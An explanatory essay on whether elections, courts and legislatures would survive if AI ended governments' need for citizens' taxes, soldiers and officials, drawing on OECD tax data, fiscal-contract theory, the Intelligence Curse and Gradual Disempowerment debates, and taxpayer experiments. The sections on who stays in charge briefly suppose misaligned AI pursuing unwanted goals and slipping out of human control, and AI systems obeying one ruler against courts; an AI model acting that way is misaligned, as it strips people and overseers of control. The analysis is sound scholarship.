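# Do democratic checks survive when AI ends a state's need for its citizens' labor?

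## What does a state need from its citizens?

Modern governments depend on their own populations. Workers and consumers pay most of the taxes, residents staff the army and the police, employees run the public offices, and nearly everyone obeys most laws without an officer present. Many scholars think rulers came to accept elections, parliaments and courts partly because they needed these contributions, and people who supply something can ask for something in return. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question of what would happen to those institutions if machines did the work and governments no longer depended on their citizens for money or military power. If one state became dominant through AI after promising to share the gains, its foreign partners would also want to know whether anyone at home could still hold it to that promise.

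A *democratic check* is an institution that can stop, reverse or punish what a government does. Examples include an election that can remove a president and a court that can strike down a decree. A parliament that approves everything the ruler sends it is not a check, even if the constitution describes it as one.

*Leverage is* the power people have over a government because they can withhold something it needs or threaten something it values. Striking railway workers have leverage even though they hold no constitutional office. A supreme court has constitutional authority but controls no money or troops, so it relies on others to carry out its rulings. Much of the argument about AI and democracy is about whether checks can last if the people who support them have no leverage.

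In economics, *rent* is income that comes from controlling a scarce asset, such as an oil field, rather than from the work of the population. A *rentier state* gets a large part of its revenue from rents. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine that compares income from AI with income from oil, lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia, Norway and Oman as examples. The term describes where a state's revenue comes from, not its type of regime, so it can apply to a democracy such as Norway.

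A *credible commitment* is a promise that others can believe because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. A borrower makes one by pledging a house as collateral. A government can make one by writing the promise into a law that independent courts enforce, or by giving the other side a way to retaliate.

### Four kinds of dependence

First, governments take tax revenue from their citizens. Workers can't easily refuse to pay, because employers usually deduct tax from their wages. To withhold tax, they have to stop working, work off the books or leave the country. Business owners can resist more easily, since they can move profits and investment elsewhere. A deliberate tax revolt therefore takes a lot of coordination, whereas a fall in employment cuts revenue without anyone intending it.

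A state needs citizens to supply force as soldiers and police. Citizens can decline to enlist, and those who serve can desert or refuse to fire on a crowd when a ruler most needs them to.

Administrative work is just as necessary. OECD's *Serving Citizens 2026* (2026) lists ordinary examples: registering births and deaths, issuing passports, handling applications for permits and benefits, and registering voters, so elections also depend on clerks. Officials can resign, work slowly, leak documents or refuse an unlawful order. Such refusal helped defeat the Kapp Putsch of March 1920. Mutinous troops seized the government quarter in Berlin and Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor, but senior civil servants would not carry out his orders and the unions called a general strike. He gave up within days.

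Everyday compliance is the hardest to see. No state employs enough officers to force everyone at once, so governments rely on most people to file honest tax returns, answer official letters and give evidence when the police ask. When large numbers stop cooperating, the cost of enforcement climbs quickly. Unlike taxes, troops and paperwork, compliance is something a government would still want from its citizens after machines had taken over all the work, because people who produce nothing can still block a road. Whether it would still need their *willing* compliance depends on how cheaply machines could watch and police them.

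### How much revenue rests on work

Revenue is the easiest of these dependencies to measure. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries, publishes the standard comparison. Two of its categories, personal income tax and social security contributions (known in the United States as payroll taxes), fall largely on work. People pay most personal income tax on wages, and employers and employees pay social security contributions mainly as a percentage of wages. Corporate income tax falls on profits, so a firm that earned more by replacing its staff with machines could pay more of it. The shares below are from the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) and cover all levels of government in 2023, the latest year with final data for every member.

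| Share of total tax revenue, 2023 (%) | OECD average | United States | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 23.7 | 40.0 | 31.1 |
| Social security contributions | 25.5 | 23.5 | 15.6 |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9 | 8.6 | 21.5 |
| Taxes on consumption | 31.3 | 16.6 | 26.2 |
| Property and other taxes | 7.7 | 11.4 | 5.6 |

The first two rows are best read together, because countries differ in how much they rely on each. Denmark, for example, collects 57.2 percent of its tax revenue from personal income tax and only 0.2 percent from social security contributions.

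Personal income tax also covers dividends, pensions and self-employed earnings, so the top row overstates what comes from wages. For a companion chapter, the OECD (2025) gathered estimates from 29 countries that separate these sources. Wages were the largest source in every country. On average, personal income tax came to 8.6 percent of GDP, including 6.0 percent from wages and only 0.5 percent from individuals' capital income. If the same proportion from wages, about 70 percent, holds for the OECD average, income tax on wages provides roughly a sixth of all tax revenue. Adding social security contributions brings the share that depends directly on employment to around 42 percent. This figure is rough because the 29 countries are not the whole membership and the American data omit state and local income tax. It also understates how much revenue depends on employment, because consumption taxes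 bring in nearly another third and most working-age households pay them out of wages.

The US federal government relies even more heavily on work for its revenue. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget analysis for Congress, estimated in its *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) that the government received $3,655 billion in the first eight months of fiscal year 2026, from October 2025 to May 2026. Individual income taxes supplied $1,910 billion of that and payroll taxes $1,227 billion, together about 86 percent. Corporate income tax supplied $210 billion, or just under 6 percent. Withheld taxes, most of which employers take out of pay, came to $2,506 billion, over two thirds of all receipts.

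The federal government relies less on corporate tax than it once did. The Congressional Research Service's *The FY2027 President's Budget in Historical Context* shows corporate tax falling from 3.5 percent of GDP in fiscal year 1962 to an estimated 1.2 percent in 2026, compared with 5.7 percent for payroll taxes. Changes in tax law explain some of the latest drop. Corporate receipts were $381 billion in fiscal 2026, about $70 billion less than the year before, and UA.News' *US budget deficit reaches nearly $2 trillion in fiscal 2026*, citing CNBC, links the decline to the tax cuts Congress passed in 2025. Large profits at AI companies will become public revenue only if a legislature taxes them, and companies lobby legislatures.

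The tax mix in OECD countries has changed little. Personal income tax and social security contributions together averaged 11.3 percent of GDP in 1965 and 17.0 percent in 2023, according to the OECD, while corporate tax rose from 2.1 to 3.8 percent, though the early averages cover fewer countries. Personal income tax has shifted somewhat away from wages. Between 2011 and 2023, the share of it that came from wages fell in 19 of the 29 countries the OECD examined, and in 17 of those 19 the share from capital income rose. Yet income tax on wages grew as a percentage of GDP in 18 of the 29. Revenue from other sources grew faster, from a low base, but governments did not come to need wage earners less.

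Ireland is the exception among rich democracies. From January to November 2026 its government took in €34.7 billion in corporation tax and €36.3 billion in income tax, according to The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026). Its two largest taxpayers are Apple and Microsoft. A state can evidently draw almost as much from company profits as from its residents' incomes without machines having replaced those residents, since almost 2.9 million people were at work in Ireland at the time. The country's fiscal council worries that ministers are spending volatile receipts on commitments that would be hard to reverse. Corporate tax also makes up a larger share of tax revenue outside the rich world. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* cites an OECD average of 17.3 percent across 135 jurisdictions in 2023, up from 12.3 percent in 2000.

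In 2025, taxes and contributions, minus cash benefits, averaged 35.1 percent of the cost of employing a single worker on the average wage in OECD countries, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026). If a firm replaces that worker with an AI system and the worker finds no other job, the government loses this revenue unless it collects more from the firm, its owners or its customers. Social spending is especially exposed because, according to the OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026), labor income is its main source of funding in most countries.

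### How far off full automation is

*Full labor automation* is the hypothetical condition in which AI and robots do nearly all economic, administrative and military work more cheaply than people. The economy of late 2026 is nowhere near it. On 4 December the OECD forecast world growth of 3.2 percent for the year and attributed part of it to a boom in AI investment, as reported in Jornal do Comércio's *OCDE eleva previsão do PIB global em 2026 para 3,2%* (2026). It estimates that wider adoption of AI could add between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity, a gain of ordinary size. Taxes on work are also still rising. CBO found both individual income taxes and payroll taxes running above the previous year's level, and Irish income tax was up 7.6 percent. These measures are coarse, since tax receipts and employment totals can hold up while AI takes over particular tasks or keeps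 young people out of particular jobs, and a forecast of near-term productivity doesn't limit what later systems will do. The OECD calls the effects of AI on employment and wages uncertain. The question about democratic checks is therefore what would happen to them if full labor automation arrived, and it can be worth answering without any view on the date.

### Four claims in a chain

The worry joins four claims, each resting on the one before:

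1. AI ends the government's need for its citizens' taxes, military service, administrative work and compliance.
2. Once the need has gone, citizens lose their leverage.
3. Without that leverage, elections, legislatures and courts weaken.
4. A state with weak checks cannot make believable promises to other states, above all a promise to share the benefits or the control of AI after it has become dominant.

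Versions of the argument's domestic part appear in Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" and in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025).

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. AI might end the need for some contributions but not others. For example, software could replace clerks and accountants while the army still needed recruits. Citizens who own shares in the automated economy might also keep paying a good part of the taxes, so the government would still need their money, though not their work.

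Even if a state no longer needs its citizens' labor, they could keep another kind of leverage, because the definition of leverage covers threats as well as withholding. A crowd that can occupy a capital has bargaining power even if none of its members has a job. That leverage would fail only if the government could also disperse the crowd without human soldiers.

Checks might also outlive the leverage that helped create them. Judges and legislators have their own reasons to defend their powers, rival factions may each prefer elections to the risk of losing everything, and the people who command the machines may have grown up believing that governments should leave office when they lose. Evidence about why rulers first conceded the vote therefore does not settle why their successors do not take it back.

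A state's promises to other countries may depend on things other than domestic checks. A government that answers to nobody at home may still keep a treaty if its partners can retaliate, or if it has already handed over something it cannot take back. Domestic checks can also lead a government to break a promise, since voters and parliaments sometimes want it broken.

A chain of claims like this is less likely to hold than it seems when told as a story. If each of the four claims has a 70 percent chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 24 percent chance. This number is only an illustration and does not measure how safe democracy is. Checks can decay for reasons unrelated to labor, and a dominant state with every check intact might still decide to keep what it had promised to share.

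## Why do some writers expect democracy to fail once labor is not needed?

Some writers worry that AI could take away citizens' leverage, so that even a well-informed public could lose its say. Much of the public worry about AI and democracy is instead about deception, such as fake videos and bot accounts that mislead voters. The writers concerned with leverage make different arguments for their conclusion, and an objection to one does not always apply to the others.

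### No return on people

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine set out the economic route in *The Intelligence Curse*, which they published in April 2025. They assume that "powerful actors", meaning states, corporations and bureaucracies with large resources, look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money through taxes and profits, and people affect whether those in charge stay there, because they can vote or threaten a revolt. The argument runs:

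1. A government that taxes work gains when its citizens become more productive, so it pays for schools and roads, runs reliable courts and protects the flow of information.
2. These investments also strengthen citizens politically. Someone with a good income and access to a fair court can press demands on the government without fearing prison.
3. Once AI does the work more cheaply, the government collects its money from AI companies and the firms that use their systems. Educating a citizen no longer raises revenue.
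4. The government therefore stops investing in citizens, employers stop hiring them, and they lose the income that helped them make demands.

Drago and Laine argue that even jobs customers want a person to do may not be safe. Parents would still want human teachers, for example, but a government with nothing to gain from educated workers would have no incentive to fund the schools. They also expect competition between states to discourage generosity, since a state that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind its rivals.

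The four steps deal only with money, but a citizen who pays no tax still has a vote, and parties already court retired people. Drago and Laine allow for this. They predict that autocracies will succumb, and they call democracy "likely a necessary precondition" for escape, citing Norway, which had strong institutions before it found oil. Their argument shows why a government would neglect people it could safely ignore, but it needs a further premise to show that an elected government could safely ignore its voters.

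Revolt is the other source of pressure Drago and Laine consider. Some oil-rich autocrats have built welfare states because they feared an uprising, but the two writers don't expect rulers to keep that fear once they have advanced AI. Better surveillance would let a ruler spot most threats early, and cheap autonomous drones could make an armed uprising hopeless. A ruler who had bought off the population could also go back to repression.

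### Less to fear, more to lose

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, had already offered a reason why elites might turn against elections. He started from work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that elites concede democracy when they fear voters' policies less or fear a revolt more, and that industrialization had both effects. Industrialists had less to fear from voters than landlords did. Voters can split a large estate into small farms, and its owner can't move it, but a car factory is worth much less in pieces, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrialists also gained from tax-funded schools. Revolt became a greater threat because cities made it easier for workers to gather and mass armies gave commoners weapons.

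Garfinkel argued that full automation would reverse both changes. Strikes and draft resistance would achieve nothing, and protests would lose much of their force if machines could suppress them. Voters would also become a greater threat to the rich, because most people might live on welfare payments while others lived on investments, nobody could claim to have earned a fortune by working, and redistribution would do less damage to production. The elite would then have little reason to grant the vote and much to gain from taking it away.

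Garfinkel also made a historical argument. States have existed for about five thousand years, but elected government became common only in the last two hundred. Some Greek city-states came close to democracy and lost it after a couple of centuries. He put the chance at roughly four in five that a substantially smaller share of people would live in democracies in a thousand years than today, assuming that people and states still existed. He later admitted that he had not worked the figure out rigorously. The historical argument is weak, because examples of two-century trends that reversed do not show how often such trends reverse, and Christianity and Islam have remained widespread for far longer. His economic argument is more useful, though it is mainly a theory of why elites conceded the vote in the first place.

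The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, extends the argument from money to social ties. He compares the future rich with feudal lords. A lord was far richer than his peasants, but he needed them to grow his food, and he dealt with a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith. An owner of capable robots would need none of them. Carvalho thinks such owners would also lose any moral attachment to democracy, because shared identity and empathy grow out of dealing with other people. They might then undo public education, pensions and other twentieth-century reforms.

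Carvalho illustrates the separation with a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and spends the profit on food, clothes and household staff, and the government taxes it at several points. If the family switches the factory to making robots that farm its land and clean its house, it no longer buys or sells anything that the government can tax. Taken literally, the example is hard to believe, since robots need chips, metals and power that no household could produce alone. Carvalho suggests that elites might trade these things among themselves, but a government can tax that trade, as well as their land. He presents the scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very bad consequences.

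### Orders with nobody to refuse them

A government that wants to ignore its voters still needs someone to carry out its decisions. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the open ways people steer a state, such as voting, from the influence they have because the state runs on human work. Officials have some discretion in how they apply the law, and civil servants were able to defy Kapp in 1920 because he could not replace them.

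Soldiers and police can refuse a government's orders. The government also can't badly mistreat the population it recruits them from, because they might overthrow it or stand by while others did. Autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before people gathered.

Some evidence supports the surveillance part. Carvalho cites Beraja and co-authors, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these helped quell it. Those governments still had human police, so the finding shows that AI can make officers more effective, but it doesn't show that a ruler can do without them.

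Kulveit and colleagues expect people to also lose influence over the law. Ministers might ask AI systems what legislation to pass, how to draft it and what the existing law means. Statutes could become so complicated that nobody could contest an official decision without another AI system to explain it. Such a state might have less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Elections and oversight boards would continue, but they would have too little effect on policy to serve as democratic checks.

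Governments would have ordinary reasons to replace soldiers and officials with AI. Automated administration could cost less, and a state that kept humans in its army and planning offices might fall behind its rivals. AI officials, if they worked as intended, wouldn't take bribes, build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience.

This route is so serious for established democracies because it removes people who might disobey on grounds of conscience. A president who loses an election now needs armed people to help him stay in office, and they can refuse. The danger of replacing them with machines depends on whose orders the machines follow. The president would not gain the same freedom if courts could override the machines, or if their designers had made them refuse illegal commands.

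### Democracy as a competitive advantage

Democracies may have spread because they outperformed other states, regardless of what their elites wanted. Kulveit, the computer scientist David Duvenaud and their colleagues give a version of this argument. States needed educated workers to compete economically and motivated soldiers to fight, so they had an incentive to fund schools and extend political rights. If AI filled both roles, a state could withdraw those rights without growing poorer or weaker.

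*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arose and lasted, gives a fuller version of this argument. Von Knebel attributes their survival to economic growth, success in war and better use of information. Acemoglu and co-authors, for example, found that GDP per capita rises by about 20 percent after a country democratizes. Soviet planners could not process enough information to run an economy efficiently. Von Knebel thinks AI could remove all these advantages. Central planners could handle far more data, automated research might go just as well under a dictator, and a robot army would not need loyal soldiers.

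Von Knebel acknowledges that the evidence for the advantages is mixed. One study of 132 countries over 37 years found that autocracies were less innovative, but other studies found no link. Democracies may have a good record in war partly because they choose their wars carefully.

This argument also has a gap. If AI made dictatorships as productive as democracies, democracies would lose an advantage but would not yet be at a disadvantage. Rivals would outcompete them only if democratic checks held them back, for example because courts delayed the building of data centers or voters spent AI revenue on pensions instead of computing power. A rich country with strong allies could live with a small disadvantage, but a large one that compounded every year might force it to choose between its checks and its security.

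### Would anyone have to plan it?

These writers disagree about what a failure would look like and how quickly it would come.

| | What would weaken the checks | How quickly | What would happen to elections | Could voters prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Intelligence Curse | Governments and companies following their revenue | As AI replaces workers; no date | No specific forecast | Yes, in a strong democracy |
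| Kulveit and colleagues | Many separate decisions to use AI | Gradually | They continue but decide less | Perhaps, but nobody has a convincing plan |
| Carvalho | Elites abandoning institutions they no longer need | Perhaps rapidly, at an unpredictable time | They could collapse along with other democratic institutions | Yes, with early reform |
| Garfinkel | Elites with less to fear and more to lose | Over several centuries | Dictatorship becomes common again | He offers no remedy |

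How a country could defend its democracy depends partly on whether anyone intends to end it. In a coup, somebody breaks the law, so a court can rule against him and officials can refuse to obey. Courts and officials have no such opportunity when democracy erodes gradually and nobody intends it. It may be legal for a ministry to buy an AI system to decide benefit claims, or for a party to let one draft its bills. Voters might welcome each step because it could save money or improve a service.

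Some writers think voters could keep democracy from failing if they act early. While people still earn wages and staff the army, they can use that leverage to secure rules that will protect them later. Carvalho urges governments to act before special interests become entrenched.

Research on recent democratic decline gives this expectation some support. Von Knebel cites a study by Boese and co-authors, which found that only a fifth of democracies avoided breakdown once a slide toward autocracy had begun. Economic development made a slide less likely to start but gave no protection afterwards. None of those cases involved full labor automation, so the figure may not hold under it, but it is still a reason not to wait until the damage is obvious.

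### Who would be left in charge?

Past automation has mostly raised wages, which is a reason to doubt that human work will ever lose its value. Garfinkel answered a reader who raised this doubt by describing an economy in which people eat cheese only in sandwiches. If machines take over cheese-making, demand for bread workers rises, but once machines make the bread too, the workers have no task left to move to. Some customers would still pay for human priests, athletes or therapists, but a strike by therapists would not threaten a government that had automated its farming, policing and fighting. The example shows what would follow from complete automation but gives no reason to expect it.

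The researcher Tom Davidson accepts more of the argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He agrees that a state has less incentive to serve citizens whose work it doesn't need, but he doubts the paper's larger conclusion that humans in general, including the most powerful, would lose control. He argues that some people will own the machines and collect the income from them. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could also have truthful AI advisers to warn them of danger, and a group that small should be able to coordinate.

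He finds the story convincing only when it involves *misaligned* AI, meaning systems that pursue something other than what people want from them, or when it ends with a small human elite in power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than those outcomes.

On the narrower question of democracy, Davidson's view supports these writers more than it challenges them. If a few officials and shareholders decide everything, democratic checks are gone, however firmly those few people remain in control.

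He also suggests putting off most work on the problem, because slow change would give people time to understand it and AI could help them respond. That advice suits a threat to everybody, which the powerful would also want to stop, much better than a threat only to ordinary citizens. In the second case, citizens would be losing the means to respond, while the people who had those means would be gaining from the change.

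In a comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit disputed that those at the top would stay in control. The British government still does many things in the king's name, although the king has little real say in them. AI systems in a ministry might likewise serve the ministry rather than the minister. If they served one person, such as the US president, the republic would become a personal dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight that.

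Another commenter objected that English and French kings lost their power through bloodshed or the threat of it. Charles I was beheaded after defying Parliament, and James II lost his throne. On this reading, power changed hands because one side could defeat the other, so control of automated weapons would matter more than who drafts the laws.

Ownership could also protect ordinary people if enough of them held a stake in the machines, but Davidson expects only a small fraction of people to own significant capital. A respondent writing on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. The respondent added that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. People who lived entirely on investments would need the state to keep enforcing their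 property rights, and people who lived on public payments would depend on the state even more directly.

The arguments about democracy also assume an unusual combination, in which machines can do all the work but people still run the state. AI able to replace generals, ministers and company directors might not stay under anyone's control, and the question of democracy would then no longer arise because people would no longer govern. Garfinkel therefore limited his forecast to futures in which people still make some of the important political decisions.

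The period between full automation and the end of human control might be short enough for elections to survive it out of habit. But an elite could stop depending on soldiers and police before full automation, while nurses and plumbers were still hard to replace. Citizens would then keep some leverage through their jobs, but they would lose the protection that comes from soldiers being able to refuse orders.

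## Does taxing people give them a say in government?

Political scientists use the term *fiscal contract* for an exchange in which rulers grant representation and people willingly pay their taxes in return. In this theory, influence goes to people who can make revenue fall, and they have seldom been the majority.

### Why a ruler would bargain

*A note on taxation, development, and representative government* (Bates and Lien, 1985) models the exchange of taxes for influence over policy, with the rise of Western European parliaments in mind. A ruler needs more revenue, but taxpayers can move or hide what he wants to tax. A wool merchant, for example, can ship through a foreign port or trade less. A landowner has fewer options, since he can't move his fields or hide them from the tax collector. The ruler can therefore raise more revenue by following taxpayers' wishes, and he gives the best terms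 to people whose wealth is easy to move.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose landowners and merchants each have taxable wealth of 100, and the ruler taxes both at 30 percent. He must choose between a policy the landowners want and one the merchants want. If he disappoints the landowners, they manage to hide 5 of their wealth. If he disappoints the merchants, they move 40 abroad.

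| The ruler adopts | Landowners' taxable wealth | Merchants' taxable wealth | Revenue at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landowners' policy | 100 | 60 | 48 |
| The merchants' policy | 95 | 100 | 58.5 |

The ruler collects 10.5 more by siding with the merchants, although contented landowners and contented merchants would pay the same tax. The number of people in each group makes no difference. Even a ruler who preferred the landowners' policy would give it up unless he valued it at more than 10.5.

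If the ruler could set separate rates, he would probably also tax the merchants more lightly, because a high rate would drive their wealth away. A group can therefore pay little tax and still have a lot of influence. The ruler cares about how much revenue he would lose by annoying each group, which can differ greatly from how much that group pays.

Bates and Lien thought their model explained the limits of democracy as well as its origins. They did not present it as showing that everyone gains a voice. In the working-paper version, they wrote that "specific fractions of the private sector can gain control over public policy".

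Margaret Levi, in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), argued that rulers don't rely on force alone because catching evaders is expensive. A ruler does best with what she called *quasi-voluntary compliance*, in which people choose to pay but know that the state punishes those who don't. They keep paying only while they trust the ruler to deliver what he promised and believe that their neighbors are paying too. A parliament can help with both, because its members hear what the money is for and see one another agree to contribute. Levi argued that English kings had less bargaining power than French kings and so had to concede more to their parliament, but that parliament later made it easier for the crown to raise taxes.

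On this account, a ruler may want a parliament for his own purposes, which makes it safer than one he merely tolerates. But a parliament's usefulness to him depends on the cost of collecting taxes by force, and software that traced every payment would lower that cost.

Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) explains why rulers who all needed money, mostly for war, ended up with such different governments. In the Dutch Republic, trade had concentrated wealth in the cities, and merchants gained a large share of political power because the state borrowed from them and taxed their business. Russia had little commercial wealth to tax or borrow, so its rulers allied with landlords and took what they needed from peasants by force. England and France combined the two methods. Whether people gained representation thus depended on who held the wealth and whether they could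 keep it from the ruler, as well as on the ruler's need for revenue.

### Being needed is not enough

A taxpayer can be valuable to a government and still have no influence over it. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, show this with a simple game. A government takes something worth 1 from a citizen, perhaps through a new tax or by removing a right. She can respond in three ways:

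- *Exit* means that she accepts the loss but changes her behavior to limit the damage. She might emigrate, move her savings, work less or vote for the opposition.
- *Voice* means that she tries to get the decision reversed, for example by protesting. This costs her something.
- *Loyalty* means that she accepts the loss and carries on as before.

If a citizen protests, the government can give back what it took from her or ignore her. If it ignores her, she can exit or remain loyal. The government also values her continued cooperation, which may include her investment or political support.

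Suppose her cooperation is worth 1.5 to the government, exit is worth 0.3 to her, and protesting costs her 0.2. If the government ignored her protest, she would exit, because 0.3 is better than the zero she gets by staying. The government would keep the 1 it took but lose cooperation worth 1.5, so it gives in. She ends up with 0.8, and protesting was worth the trouble. Changing either of the first two numbers changes the result:

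| The citizen's position | Value of her cooperation to the government | Value of exit to her | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government needs her and she can leave | 1.5 | 0.3 | She protests and the government gives in |
| The government needs her but she can't leave | 1.5 | −0.2 | She accepts the loss |
| She can leave but the government doesn't need her | 0.4 | 0.3 | She leaves and the government lets her go |

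A government that foresaw all this would take nothing from the citizen in the top row, so she would get her way without having to protest.

Clark and colleagues use East Germany to illustrate the middle row. The communist government needed its workers, and in 1961 it built the Berlin Wall to stop them from leaving. For decades most East Germans appeared loyal. In May 1989 Hungary began to open its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out, and large protests followed. The party eventually opened the Wall. On this reading, the party had always depended on its citizens but could ignore them while they had nowhere to go. Moscow's unwillingness to send troops also mattered, so we can't tell from this case how much the open border achieved by itself.

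Full labor automation would push many citizens toward the bottom row. They could still stop working, but that would barely affect the government. The model also allows a more hopeful result, because a citizen's cooperation can include her vote. As long as elections are real, losing leverage as taxpayers would not necessarily leave people powerless, but their influence would depend far more on elections, which a government might want to weaken.

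### Who would bargain over AI profits?

If AI companies earned most of the taxable income, their owners would have most of the bargaining power by Bates and Lien's reasoning. The total tax base in the earlier example was 200. If AI companies accounted for 190 of that and households for 10, a complete household tax strike would cost the government 3 at a tax rate of 30 percent. If the companies moved a quarter of their taxable profits abroad, the government would lose just over 14. A government that cared only about revenue would side with the companies in any dispute.

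Such a state would still represent some people. Company owners might insist on courts that protected their contracts or a council that approved new taxes, and these bodies could stop the government from acting arbitrarily. The rest of the population might have no part in them, in which case the fiscal contract would still operate but would no longer include most people.

According to Clark and colleagues, owners of capital already have an advantage of this kind. Capital is generally easier to move than labor, so they expect its owners to have more influence even where a government depends equally on capital and workers. Their example is the financial crisis of 2008, when the US government rescued the banks quickly but was slower and more reluctant to help carmakers. Clark and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the banks' greater ability to take their business elsewhere. But officials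 also feared that failing banks would bring down the rest of the economy, so the speed of the rescue is weak evidence that mobility brings influence.

AI companies could move some of their wealth more easily than the rest. They can shift profits and intellectual property between countries on paper, and Ireland's large receipts from Apple and Microsoft show how much tax revenue can depend on a company's choice of country. A finished data center, like a field, can't be moved, and a government could seize it. Like the industrialists in Garfinkel's argument, its owner could only threaten to build the next one elsewhere, so the company would have the most influence while it was expanding.

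Bates and Lien's model suggests that owners of movable capital would keep their influence only as long as the government can't run the AI systems without them. In Clark and colleagues' model, a government leaves an investor alone only if it gains more from her continued investment than from taking her assets now. A state that seized the data centers and had AI design and operate their successors might not need workers or shareholders.

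### Do taxes make countries more democratic?

In *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004), Michael Ross used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 to test two versions of the claim that taxation leads to democracy. One is that heavy taxes lead people to demand a voice, and the other is that people object when they pay a lot and get little back. Ross found little evidence that higher taxes as a share of national income made countries more democratic, but countries did tend to become more democratic when taxes rose relative to government spending on services.

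Suppose two governments each collect 20 percent of national income in tax. One spends 20 percent, while the other has oil revenue and spends 35 percent. Their citizens carry the same tax burden, but those in the oil state get more services in return. Ross's finding implies that they would put less pressure on their government to democratize. Income from AI could have the same effect if a government used it to improve services without raising taxes.

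Wilson Prichard, Paola Salardi and Paul Segal re-examined the question in 2018 with a newer dataset of government revenue and found that countries relying more on taxes and less on other revenue tended to be more democratic. This pattern depends a good deal on oil producers.

Neither study can settle why taxes and democracy go together. A government may extend the vote first and then raise taxes, because voters will accept taxes that they would resist from a dictator. Or a competent administration might make a country better at both collecting taxes and holding elections. Alvarado et al. (2024) similarly argue that research on revenue and governance has had difficulty identifying the mechanism because it relies on national data, which is one reason researchers have turned to experiments on individual citizens.

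### What experiments on taxpayers have found

The fiscal contract requires taxpayers to want a say and the government to have a reason to give them one. The experiments below deal almost entirely with taxpayers. They can show whether paying tax makes someone more likely to attend a meeting or sign a petition, but the government may still ignore what is said at the meeting or asked for in the petition.

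Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied a 2016 campaign by the provincial government to collect more property tax in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Most residents had never registered with the state or faced a demand for formal taxes before. The study randomized which of the city's 356 neighborhoods got the campaign, in which collectors went from house to house. In those neighborhoods, 11.6 percent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 percent in the others.

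The campaign also made residents more likely to attend a government town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government's performance. Participation rose by about 5 percentage points, or 31 percent, which implies an increase from roughly 16 to 21 percent. Taking part cost the average citizen about as much as a household earned in a day, and people in the taxed neighborhoods spent 43 percent more on it than people elsewhere.

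These results are strong because the collectors went to randomly chosen neighborhoods. But the results don't show that people changed their behavior because they paid, since nearly nine in ten owners in the taxed neighborhoods still did not pay. Weigel also found that the campaign improved residents' opinion of the provincial government. They thought it had more revenue, lost less of it on the way and had a greater responsibility to provide public goods. Some may have gone to meetings because the state now seemed able to do something for them. If so, a government with plenty of AI revenue could encourage participation by visiting people and offering services, without taxing anyone.

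Kananga also had almost no experience of formal taxation. The experiment shows what can happen when a weak state starts collecting taxes, but automation would end taxes on work in countries where people have voted and paid taxes for generations. Citizens there might keep their political habits for a long time, or they might lose interest in politics once they stopped seeing deductions from their pay.

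Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, compared taxes directly with *windfalls*, meaning revenue that a government receives without taxing its citizens. She ran her experiments during a public awareness campaign with 1,863 people in Indonesia, varying both the source of revenue and the information participants received. In an early version, she found that people were more motivated to monitor and punish the government when they paid taxes, according to the Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?*

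Other researchers later checked Paler's calculations using her data and code. According to FORRT, a project that tracks replications, they reproduced seven of eight claims, three precisely and four approximately. FORRT lists the attempt as failed because of the remaining claim, which makes the result sound worse than it was. Because the check reused the original data, it could not show whether a new group of Indonesians would respond in the same way.

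Lucy Martin, a political scientist, proposed that loss aversion makes taxpayers more demanding. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, so someone who has earned money and had to give up part of it may resent a corrupt official more than someone who never had the money. In laboratory games in Uganda, taxation made participants 12 percent more willing to punish a leader, even though punishment cost them something. Among the group with the most experience of paying taxes, the increase was 30 percent. Martin's additional experiments supported this explanation. But a laboratory game removes many of the reasons people stay quiet in real life, such as fear of the police.

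A larger study in Ghana and Uganda found that taxes had no special effect. In *On Revenues and Accountability* (2018), de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues ran the same experiment with representative samples in both countries, varying whether participants considered money from taxes, oil or foreign aid. Roughly half were willing to sign petitions or donate money to have the spending scrutinized, whichever source it came from. In *Taxation without representation?*, another version of the study, de la Cuesta and colleagues reported that even people who paid taxes did not take more action over them.

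*Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019) poses a serious problem for the idea that taxation is what makes citizens watch their governments. It suggests two explanations for why people demand as much accountability for oil and aid money as for taxes. Many people in developing countries pay value-added tax, which shops include in their prices, so they may not notice how much they contribute. They may also feel that all public money belongs to them, including money from oil and aid.

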